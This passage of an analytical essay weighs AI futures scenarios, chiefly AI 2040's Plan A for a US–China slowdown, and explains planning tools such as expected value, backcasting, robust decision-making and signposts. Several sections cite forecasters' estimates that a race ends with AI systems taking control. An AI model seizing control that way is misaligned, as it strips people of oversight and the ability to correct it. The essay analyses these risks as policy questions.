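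The authors also disagree with each other about how bad a race would be. Kokotajlo gives Plan D a 30 percent chance and thinks AI systems would take control in 90 percent of such cases, so his chance of a race that ends in an AI takeover is about 27 percent. Ryan Greenblatt, who joined the team for the second scenario, estimates 28 and 45 percent, so his chance of that outcome is about 13 percent.

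Plan S has no numbers attached, but the AI Futures Project, in a comment thread on the launch post, calls it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". The group still prefers Plan A because it expects a total halt to break down within a decade or so, after which the race would resume with less safety research done. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, prefers Plan S. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce the evidence to persuade world leaders to stop altogether.

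### The chance that Plan A happens and works

Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, where the odds of death are one in six, or about 17 percent. The chance that the plan happens and avoids catastrophe is therefore about 4 to 17 percent (0.05 × 0.85 to 0.20 × 0.85).

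Hamamoto and Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, both give 3 to 15 percent for Plan A. The odds in the interview are probably higher because they include plans that only resemble it. According to Hamamoto, the authors also put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover under Plan A at 70 to 81 percent. Friedman adds that, by their estimate, the deal has about a 48 percent chance of breaking down or running into serious trouble in its first decade. The chance of success depends on which figure one uses and what counts as success.

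| What has to happen | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A or something like it, without catastrophe | 5–20% × 85% | 4–17% |
| Plan A itself, without an AI takeover | 3–15% × 70–81% | 2–12% |
| Plan A itself, with the deal in good order after ten years | 3–15% × 52% | 2–8% |
| Plan A itself, leading to a great future | 3–15% × 42% | 1–6% |

These ranges are as wide as possible because one end combines all the lowest estimates and the other combines all the highest. No single author necessarily holds either combination. Even so, the authors do not expect the future they describe. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez that, all things considered, he thinks people will not solve the problems in time.

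### What critics mean by "implausible"

The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that Plan A seemed "so implausible to me that I'm not sure where to start". He disagrees mainly with the forecast behind the recommendation, rather than with the diplomacy. In the passage that Zvi quotes, Lee says that he doesn't think superintelligence implies anything near omnipotence, and that people on each side of this question find the other side baffling. If he is right, governments following Plan A would be guarding against a danger that does not exist. Zvi agrees that anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon should oppose Plan A and say so plainly, but he thinks the doubters are wrong. Evidence about what AI can do would therefore help to settle the disagreement, unlike evidence about relations between Washington and Beijing.

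James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objects to the scenario's economics, in which the American economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032 alone. Quoted by Hamamoto, he doubts there is any realistic scenario for this "that isn't really science fantasy", and says even 50 percent over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. The authors say they are unsure of the figures and confident only that AI would transform the economy. Zvi also finds the projections too optimistic, but thinks the plan could survive much slower growth. Perhaps it could, since fewer people would presumably lose their jobs. But the plan relies on growth to pay for the new incomes and to give other countries a reason to follow the rules, and slower growth would leave less for both.

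Other readers consider how many things have to go right. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, at first thought the plan was unrealistic because it needed too many improbable events. He later decided that this only showed how hard the problem was. Zvi defends the plan by arguing that any detailed scenario contains unlikely events, including whichever one comes true. That is a good defence of the details. In the story, for example, China builds data centres in Canada. Kyle Corbitt objects that Canadian voters would never allow this, but most of the plan doesn't depend on it. The plan does need an agreement between the United States and China, however, so the improbability of an agreement counts against it. Greenblatt's defence is stronger. He thinks a partial or badly executed version would still help, which would mean that the plan needs fewer things to go right than the story does.

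The timetable may also be too slow by Kokotajlo's own forecast. The president in the story acts in 2029, a year before AI would otherwise have automated AI research. But in July 2026 Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028, in which case the president would act too late. Governments could start earlier, and Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

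### Whether governments would accept the deal

Friedman argues that Plan A mistakes a shared interest for a bargain that both sides would accept. Inspectors can check whether a country is keeping an agreement, but they can't give it a reason to sign or stay. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which would appeal to Beijing but be hard for Washington to accept. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Kokotajlo partly agrees, since he has said that the side that is behind will generally have more reason to want a deal.

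Friedman also objects that the United States is not a single decision-maker. Congress controls spending, courts hear disputes over property, private companies own the laboratories, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. He argues that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy depends on.

He is right, and his point shows the limit of the rule that America chooses well. A doctor advises one patient, but "The United States adopts Plan A" stands for hundreds of decisions by people who disagree, some of whom would lose money or power by it. The scenario may still be a fair test of what would happen after those decisions, but it is not evidence that anyone could get them made.

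When Rodriguez asked about rivals cooperating, Kokotajlo pointed to the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union coordinated closely even while Soviet agents spied on the atomic bomb project. The example shows that enemies can work together without trust, but Germany had invaded one country and declared war on the other, and no AI system has yet given rival governments so strong a reason to cooperate. Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines and limited inspections, and treat Plan A as a distant possible endpoint. The authors have moved a little in his direction. According to Hamamoto, they wrote in August that it might be good to start with domestic regulation and later extend it into an international agreement.

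The blogger 1a3orn points out that the plan says little about how governments would decide together which kinds of AI training to allow. In one episode, the test is whether a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers a practice unsafe. Under the deal, each country could see what the other was doing with its computers and, if the agreement failed, cripple much of the other's AI industry. 1a3orn thinks governments would want something more like the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures before making themselves so vulnerable.

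One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, and that even a loose arrangement would be far better than the present situation. But 1a3orn had doubted that governments would sign such a deal, which is a question of plausibility. The reply defends the deal as preferable if they did sign, so it is compatible with 1a3orn's doubt and does not answer it. Similarly, when critics say that neither America nor China would ever agree, Zvi answers, "Not with that attitude". This is a fair thing to tell people who might help bring a deal about, but it is no reason to think a deal more likely.

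The authors have a stronger reply to critics who compare Plan A with an ideal. Algorism, which calls the scenario the strongest proposal yet for slowing the race, reports that the authors ask critics to judge it against real alternatives and not a "hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which no one makes hard choices. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the authors call the objections of Ngo and 1a3orn constructive but accuse Krier of seriously mischaracterising the proposal.

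### Wishes and concessions in one story

Ngo's main complaint is that *AI 2040* is an "optimistic forecast" rather than a forecast or a set of recommendations. Its authors left out both events they thought too unlikely and events they did not want, so readers cannot tell why any particular event is included. His example is the handover of authority to AI in 2040, which could be the best outcome the authors can imagine, the most realistic good outcome, or the one easiest to persuade people to aim for. Ngo would want the handover to take far longer, because ordinary people could not understand and consent to it so quickly.

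Zvi says that the authors would also prefer a slower handover, which would make its speed a concession to realism. However, Astral Codex Ten says that the jump to superintelligence soon afterwards is there "just for narrative flow", and that people should give AI systems until 2100 if they need that long to be sure it is safe. So part of the timetable serves the story and is neither what the authors want nor what they expect.

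Elsewhere the authors do label their concessions. In 2032 every American adult receives $45,000 a year, while people in other countries get an average of $1,200. According to Hamamoto, the authors call this "a concession to political reality" and do not consider it fair. Without that note, readers could reasonably have concluded that the authors thought the difference was fair.

Larsen, the lead author, has answered Ngo's complaint by pointing to a supplement that explains which parts of the scenario are aspirational and which are realistic. The supplement helps only readers who open it. 1a3orn, who wrote a long critique of the plan, still could not tell which parts were predictions and which were hopes.

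Zvi defends the format by arguing that a story has to follow one path and that having no story would be much worse. He also rejects Ngo's advice to remove the dates after the deal, because critics would then complain that there were no dates. He is probably right on both points, and many of the details that Ngo himself found valuable would be hard to convey in another form. But the authors could have kept the story and put a short label beside each main event, as they did with the payments abroad.

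Labels matter because most people will only hear a summary. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the authors' view as being that people can't stave off superintelligence but can slow it down. The authors had included a plan for halting it indefinitely and thought that plan might be better than their own. The summary turned their recommended date into a claim that superintelligence is inevitable. Ngo has a related worry that if the best-known advocates of caution recommend a handover by 2040, people who want something slower may find it harder to get a hearing.

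### Five elements, judged four ways

The first two elements in the table below come from *AI 2027* and the other three from *AI 2040*. "Authors" marks a judgement that the authors state or that follows directly from their figures, and "critics" marks a judgement from someone outside the team. Where no critic is listed, none of the critics discussed here has given a clear view.

| Element | Possible? | Plausible? | Probable? | Preferable? |
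|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses people at every task by the end of 2027 | **Authors:** yes | **Authors:** yes, though 2027's progress could take five times as long. **Critics:** Ngo expects a more gradual change | **Authors:** the likeliest year at publication, but below 50 percent | **Authors:** no |
| Companies race, and AI takes control | **Authors:** yes | **Authors:** yes. **Critics:** Lee doubts that AI would be so powerful | **Authors:** about 27 percent for Kokotajlo and 13 percent for Greenblatt | **Authors:** no. **Critics:** no |
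| The US and China agree on a slowdown in 2029 | **Authors:** yes. **Critics:** Friedman accepts that some cooperation is possible | **Authors:** "plausible enough to aim for". **Critics:** Friedman says no | **Authors:** no, 3 to 15 percent | **Authors:** yes. **Critics:** Friedman would start with narrower agreements, and Soares prefers a shutdown |
| The American economy grows by 50 percent in 2032 | **Authors:** yes | **Authors:** yes, on their economic model. **Critics:** Pethokoukis says no | **Authors:** unsure of the figure, even if the US adopts the plan | **Authors:** yes, if people share the gains. **Critics:** Ngo doubts that anyone wants such rapid change |
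| Governments hand over much of their authority to AI in 2040 | **Authors:** yes, if people learn how to make AI trustworthy | **Authors:** yes, after a decade of work. **Critics:** Soares doubts it with anything like present methods | **Authors:** no, since a deal that lasts ten years has a chance of 8 percent at most | **Authors:** yes, but more slowly. **Critics:** Ngo wants it far slower |

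## How to use the four judgements in strategy for advanced AI

Anyone planning for advanced AI can use judgements of possibility and plausibility to decide which futures to consider. They can then use their preferences to choose what to aim for, and probabilities to decide how much weight to give each future. Influence, meaning how far the planner's own actions would change the probabilities, connects these last two judgements. Planners estimate it with conditional forecasts of what would happen under each plan.

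The expected value of a plan *a* is

EV(a) = Σ P(w | a) × V(a, w),

summed over all the worlds *w* that might come about. P(w | a) is the chance of a world if the planner adopts the plan, and V(a, w) is how good the result would be by the planner's values. Wanting a world affects V, but it should affect P only if someone acts on the wish.

### An invented decision

Suppose an adviser to the government of a large country is planning for the next ten years. She considers three worlds, with probabilities invented for this example. In the first, AI advances fast and governments reach no agreement to control it (50 percent). In the second, the leading countries agree to limit dangerous development and let inspectors check that they comply (10 percent). In the third, progress is slow (40 percent).

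The government could prepare only for an agreement, by training inspectors and developing equipment to check data centres. It could prepare only for no agreement, by strengthening cyber defences and planning for accidents. Or it could split the money between the two. The adviser scores each result from 0 to 100. All three plans score the same if progress is slow, because the government would have time to change course.

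| Plan | Fast AI, no agreement | Verified agreement | Slow progress | Expected value | Expected value with wishful weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare only for an agreement | 10 | 90 | 60 | 38 | 67.5 |
| Prepare only for no agreement | 40 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 57 |
| Mixed | 32 | 80 | 60 | 48 | 65.8 |

Under her probabilities, the best plan is to prepare only for no agreement. The last column shows what happens if she wants an agreement so much that she changes the probabilities to 15, 50 and 35 percent. She then prepares only for an agreement, expecting 67.5 points. Under her original probabilities, that plan is worth 38 points, 12 fewer than the best plan.

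Both calculations use the same payoffs. Her only error is in the weights, so she can correct it without changing how valuable she thinks an agreement would be.

### When effort changes the odds

So far the government's choice has had no effect on which world arrives. But a large country might make an agreement more likely, for instance by showing that inspectors can do their job without learning commercial secrets. Suppose the mixed plan raises the chance of an agreement from 10 to 20 percent and lowers the chance of fast AI without one from 50 to 40. Its expected value is then

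0.40 × 32 + 0.20 × 80 + 0.40 × 60 = 52.8.

If preparing only for an agreement raises the chance of one to 25 percent, that plan scores 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 90 + 0.40 × 60 = 50. Preparing only for no agreement still scores 50, so the mixed plan is best. The adviser can recommend it while thinking there is an 80 percent chance of no agreement, much as *AI 2040* recommends a plan that it describes as unlikely.

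A fatalist who thinks an agreement is too unlikely to bother with would prepare only for no agreement and lose 2.8 points. An enthusiast who prepares only for an agreement would lose the same amount.

The adviser doesn't need to know her government's influence precisely. Each percentage point of probability that the mixed plan moves from the first world to the second adds 0.48 points to the plan's value, so it becomes the better plan once it raises the chance of an agreement by about 4.2 points. If she suspects that her estimate of 10 points is too hopeful, she can halve it and the mixed plan still scores higher, though only by 50.4 to 50. She should also ask someone with no stake in the plan to estimate its influence.

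She also has to know what a published forecast already assumes. Suppose the forecasters think her government has an even chance of adopting the mixed plan, which would raise the chance of an agreement from 10 to 20 percent. Their overall forecast would be 15 percent. If she adds 10 points to that figure for the plan, she gets 25 percent and counts part of the plan's effect twice.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) avoids this problem by leaving out any action by the UK government, so that officials can test policies against the scenarios. A scenario may therefore be unpleasant partly because the government does not respond to events in it.

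### Working back from an aim

A planner who has chosen an aim still has to find a way to reach it. Backcasting starts from a preferred future and works back to the steps that would lead there. The energy researcher Amory Lovins called a similar method "backward-looking analysis" in 1977. John Robinson introduced the term "backcasting" in *Energy backcasting* (1982), where he proposed setting policy goals and then working out how to meet them.

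In *Futures under glass*, Robinson (1990) recommended backcasting for changes over 20 to 100 years. According to *Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024), planners following his procedure first settle the purpose of the study, set goals and limits, describe the present system and list the factors outside their control. They then build scenarios that meet the goals and examine their effects.

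The adviser might want the agreement to be in force by 2032. Inspectors would then need access to data centres in 2031, and governments would have to sign in 2030. Before signing, governments would need to try inspections at a few sites, perhaps in 2029, with equipment that engineers had tested in 2028. So somebody needs to pay engineers in 2027. Planners who started from today's diplomacy might have left the equipment until after the signing.

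The strongest argument for backcasting is that planning around a forecast can help make it come true. WikiEducator's *Backcasting explained* gives the example of an agency that expects road traffic to grow by 50 percent in ten years and builds roads to carry it. The new roads make driving easier, which helps traffic grow. An agency that aimed to cut traffic by 20 percent would spend its money differently. A scenario also becomes more likely if enough people work towards it, as the Blog of the APA's *Backcasting* (2026) notes.

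Backcasting is worth the effort only for some goals. Mattias Höjer and his colleagues first check whether people could reach the goal without changing the structure of the system. If so, they recommend ordinary planning. Kishita and colleagues think backcasting suits complex problems that need large changes and involve conflicts between people's values.

A backcast can fail by making a path look like a prediction. The adviser's path has five steps, and she still has to estimate the chance of each one given the earlier ones. A backcast can also fail by laying out a workable path to a bad goal, because the method doesn't test whether the goal is good.

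Planners can also work backwards from a future they want to avoid. For example, they could start with a loss of control over AI in 2032 and ask what must have happened first. A long chain of necessary steps then helps them, because preventing any one step would block that route to the disaster.

### Plans that hold up in several futures

The adviser may have little confidence in her estimates of 50, 10 and 40 percent. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision-making for such cases. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for what the bad results have in common, change the plan to deal with it, and run the model again. When RAND researchers tested a Californian water agency's plan, they found it most vulnerable to a combination of drier weather, less water soaking into the ground and delays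 in recycling waste water. The Grantham Institute's *Futures Analysis for Climate Mitigation* (2019) recommends the approach for finding climate policies that can cope with many plausible outcomes.

The adviser can apply a simple version of this to the invented decision by measuring each plan's regret in each world, which is how far the plan falls short of the best one for that world. Preparing only for an agreement has a regret of 30 points if fast AI arrives without one, and preparing only for no agreement has the same regret if an agreement comes. The mixed plan's regret is never more than 10 points.

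She can also work out which probabilities would make each plan best, as with the charging depot for driverless taxis. If effort does not change the odds, the mixed plan has the highest expected value whenever an agreement is between 0.4 and 2.2 times as likely as fast AI without one. If the chance of slow progress is fixed at 40 percent, that means a chance of agreement between about 17 and 41 percent.

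The weakness of this approach is that the answer depends on which worlds someone lists. Suppose a colleague adds a world in which one side secretly breaks the agreement, where the mixed plan scores 15 and preparing only for no agreement scores 50. The mixed plan's largest regret is now 35, so a planner who simply minimises the largest regret will switch to preparing only for no agreement, even if the new world has one chance in a thousand. To avoid this, she has to ask how likely the new world would need to be to justify the switch, and whether it could be that likely. Robust decision-making uses probabilities later than ordinary forecasting does, but it is hard to do without them altogether.

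### Several futures in European planning

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, applies similar ideas to AI in five scenarios. In "Plateau", progress slows. In "Big AI", a few companies dominate. In "Arms Race", the United States and China compete for strategic advantage. In "Diplomacy", governments cooperate after a serious incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk. In "Takeoff", AI systems automate their own improvement.

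The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* uses these scenarios to choose policies for Europe. Evaluators started with more than forty measures and kept twenty that they expected to do well in all five scenarios. One is a single European capital market, which would make it easier for AI companies to raise money. The think tank rates it critical in Big AI and Arms Race but less urgent in Plateau. Linking policies to scenarios in this way is much more useful than listing scenarios and then making unrelated recommendations, because readers can check each claim against each future.

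The think tank says it favoured robust and achievable measures over those specific to one scenario. But choosing measures that work in every scenario excludes some that work in only one. For example, a legal power to shut down data centres in an emergency might be useless in Plateau but vital in Takeoff, and nobody can judge whether it is worth having without a probability for Takeoff.

The think tank also warns against picking individual measures from the list, because some depend on others. If that is right, leaving out one measure can weaken others, which makes the package less robust than the individual measures.

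The Centre for Future Generations built the scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents at least triple the speed of AI research. These give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers, from which it removed those it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It considered giving the remaining scenarios probabilities but decided against it, so as to focus on the decisions that could lead to each one.

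Readers therefore cannot assume that a missing future is unlikely. The team left out futures in which powerful open models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It says it did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. Another rule removed futures in which there is no international agreement, one developer leads every rival by a year, and the American lead over China is under a year. The last two conditions conflict only if the leading developer is American, so the rule may also have removed futures in which a Chinese developer is well ahead.

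For the same reason, the scenarios cannot support the headline of the Centre for Future Generations' press release, *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*. The release notes that all five scenarios involve significant transformation, but this reflects what the team chose to write about. Business as usual may well be unlikely, but showing that would take a forecast, and much more than a forecast would be needed to show that it is impossible.

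The Government Office for Science likewise published five scenarios without likelihoods. The scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and the real future may contain parts of several, so officials could not simply give each one a percentage. They could, however, assign probabilities to the three trajectories behind the scenarios, in which AI progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off. The office already makes forecasts in the same document, for example that AI capabilities will keep increasing and that a few companies will probably still dominate the most advanced development, so it can presumably say something about how likely the trajectories are.

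Researchers at CEPS, another Brussels think tank, combined several futures with backcasting. *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop with 21 experts about Europe in 2045. The organisers picked two futures. One has global coordination, company-led AI research, rapid progress and widespread automation. The other has divided global governance, government-led research, slower progress and AI that mostly helps people do their jobs. The organisers did not ask the experts which future was more likely or better.

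The experts then worked back from each future to the policies Europe would need. Aires Gomes and colleagues found this conceptually difficult because the participants were not working with a future they wanted. They had to pursue a good result in a world somebody else had chosen, which is closer to stress-testing than to Robinson's method. The exercise still exposed some problems. *Through the silicon crystal ball* (Kyosovska and Crichton-Miller, 2026) reports that participants in the fast future wanted large-scale redistribution of wealth but classed it as "difficult and long-term". In that future, people might lose their jobs before the redistribution began.

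Kyosovska and Crichton-Miller conclude that the future of European AI is "less a prediction problem than a design problem". That is true of how Europe trains workers or buys AI for its hospitals, but much less true of how quickly American and Chinese companies improve their models, because Europe has little influence over that pace and mostly has to predict it.

Writing several scenarios does not guarantee that anyone will use them. Chermack and colleagues report that only some of the 24 Australian companies that published climate scenarios showed concrete changes in investment, business models or risk management. Rejected scenarios can still have an effect later. After the leaders of NASA's Johnson Space Center turned down the scenario about commercial and international partners, discussion of it continued, and the centre eventually formed such partnerships and created the post of chief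 technologist.

### Signposts for changing the plan

A planner preparing for several futures needs to know when to stop preparing for all of them. Signposts are observations, chosen in advance, that would lead to a change of plan. England's Environment Agency uses them in its Thames Estuary plan, which protects London from flooding. The agency tracks indicators such as sea level, and the plan sets out which defences to build as they change. At a review in 2023, the agency brought forward the date for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

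The adviser could use the first joint inspection of a data centre as a signpost. Under the mixed plan, an agreement has a 20 percent chance and fast AI without one has a 40 percent chance, a ratio of 0.5. Suppose she thinks a joint inspection will take place by the end of 2029 in 70 percent of cases where an agreement is coming, but in only 10 percent of cases where fast AI arrives without one. If the inspection happens, Bayes' rule gives a new ratio of 0.5 × 70/10 = 3.5. This is above the upper limit of 2.2, so the government should prepare only for an agreement. If there is no inspection by then, the ratio falls to 0.5 × 30/90, or about 0.17. This is below the lower limit of 0.4, so the government should prepare only for no agreement, unless further effort could still change the odds.

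A signpost has the same advantage as saying in advance what would change a forecast: a missed inspection is harder to explain away.

Signposts fail when they appear too late. If training enough inspectors takes two years, a sign that comes six months before the agreement doesn't leave enough time. This problem is serious when AI advances fast, because several months of rapid progress might pass before outsiders hear about it. The adviser should look for earlier signs, even if they are less reliable, or begin the slowest preparations without waiting. Waiting can also mean losing influence, since a country that commits early may shape the rules. Chermack and colleagues describe a similar tension in business between keeping options open and moving first to pre-empt rivals.

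People can also manipulate a signpost once they know about it. Two governments that wanted to look cooperative could stage one inspection at an unimportant site.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Publishing a forecast can change the future. In 1948 the American sociologist Robert Merton called a false belief a "self-fulfilling prophecy" if it leads people to act in ways that make it true. He imagined a sound bank whose customers hear that it is about to fail. They all withdraw their money, and it fails.

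Merton had described the opposite effect in 1936. Karl Marx predicted that workers would become ever poorer, and Merton thought the prediction had encouraged them to form unions, which helped to keep it from coming true.

Warnings about AI can defeat themselves in the same way. Suppose that a serious AI accident has a 40 percent chance if nobody expects one, and that governments respond to a published probability *p* by taking precautions. The real chance is then

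f(p) = 0.40 − 0.5p.

Publishing a forecast can make it wrong. If an event has a 40 percent chance when no forecast is published, and people's response lowers that chance by half a point for every point in the published figure, then publishing 40 percent lowers the real chance to 20 percent. A forecast p stays correct after publication only if p = 0.40 − 0.5p, which gives about 27 percent. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon showed that such a forecast can exist as long as people's response changes smoothly with the published figure.

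It is more honest to publish a pair of conditional forecasts, such as 40 percent if governments do nothing and 20 percent if they take named precautions, than to exaggerate the risk. A forecaster who cared only about preventing accidents might publish 60 percent because that would lower the real chance to 10, but this would probably work only until the audience noticed. People might then ignore accurate warnings too.

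Conditional forecasts also make it easier to judge a successful warning fairly. If governments take the precautions and no accident happens, critics cannot fairly call the 40 percent forecast a mistake. But the forecaster cannot claim success without evidence of what would have happened without the precautions. Before 2000, companies and governments spent heavily to fix computers that stored years as two digits, and few serious failures followed. People still disagree about how much of that spending was necessary, partly because countries that prepared less, such as Italy, also had few serious problems.

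Merton's bank raises a harder problem, because it survives or fails depending on which outcome everyone expects. A forecast of either outcome could come true if everyone believed it, so a respected forecaster would help to determine the outcome as well as predict it.

### Does talk of a race create one?

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on a forthcoming paper, argues that the AI race between the US and China is overstated and that describing it as a contest for decisive strategic advantage could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If each government expects the other to race, each has a reason to hurry and to avoid agreements that might slow it down.

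The article shows that many people had something to gain from the idea. Defence contractors used it to argue for larger military AI budgets, and technology companies used it to argue against regulation. The article reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. These motives do not show that the claim was false.

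The evidence about China is more relevant. Its main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The country's latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, says only that China will explore ways to develop general AI. According to Transformer, a serious state effort would require centralised computing power, and the government has made no concerted attempt to centralise it. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but their companies have spent much less than American ones.

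This is good evidence against the claim that Beijing is already running a state-led race to superintelligence, although a public plan would not reveal a secret programme. It is weaker evidence about what Beijing would do if it came to believe superintelligence was close.

It also creates a difficulty for the self-fulfilling prophecy. American politicians and executives have talked about a race since 2017, but if China still isn't racing, the talk has not yet made it race. The United States has changed more. It restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, and its 2025 AI Action Plan opens by saying that the country is in a race for global dominance. But concern about China's armed forces could have caused both the talk and the export controls. The article's most direct evidence of harm is a remark by a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai, who said that the plan's opening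 line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

The claim that race talk makes cooperation harder seems plausible and fairly well supported. It is also plausible, but unproven, that such talk will create a full race. The Centre for Future Generations offers a useful signpost here. It counts the rivalry as escalating if both governments launch big projects, such as investments of more than $10 billion, to outpace each other. People who think the race is already under way and people who think it is a fiction could both estimate how likely this is to happen by the end of 2028.

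The adviser should count her own government's statements among its actions. If the government publicly prepares only for a race, and doing so lowers the chance of an agreement from 10 to 5 percent, the plan's expected value falls from 50 to 49. The loss is small because that plan gains little from an agreement. For a government following the mixed plan, the same drop in probability would lower the expected value by 2.4.

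### What a target tells a forecaster

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. When Altman announced the target in October 2025, he said the company might completely fail to meet it. He was stating an intention, so reporting it as OpenAI's prediction changes what he said.

The target is still evidence, because it suggests that OpenAI will give the project money, staff and computing power. Suppose that before hearing of it, a forecaster saw an even chance that OpenAI would make an all-out effort. She thinks such an effort has a 40 percent chance of success by March 2028, and a half-hearted one 10 percent. Her forecast is

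0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25.

If the target makes her 90 percent sure that the effort will be all-out, her forecast rises to 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.37. The target cannot raise her forecast above 40 percent, however firmly the company commits to it, because it is evidence only of how hard people will try, not of how difficult the problem is. To go higher, she would need evidence about the research itself, such as test results.

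Earlier targets show why a government's commitment to a goal and its chance of reaching it need separate estimates. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and NASA met it. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason and hold conversations. It funded the project for all ten years, but the machines fell well short of those hopes. Both governments were serious, so nobody could have predicted from that alone which project would succeed.

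A company may also choose a date it expects to miss, because a tight deadline makes people work faster. If OpenAI announces success in March 2028, outsiders will have to check what it means by "researcher". A system that runs experiments chosen by people would be much less significant than one that chooses its own research questions and needs no supervision.

The announcement may also lead rival companies to try to reach the goal first and governments to prepare earlier. The adviser can prepare early without believing the date. If her inspectors need two years of training, a 37 percent chance of automated AI research by March 2028 is a good reason to begin recruiting them now.
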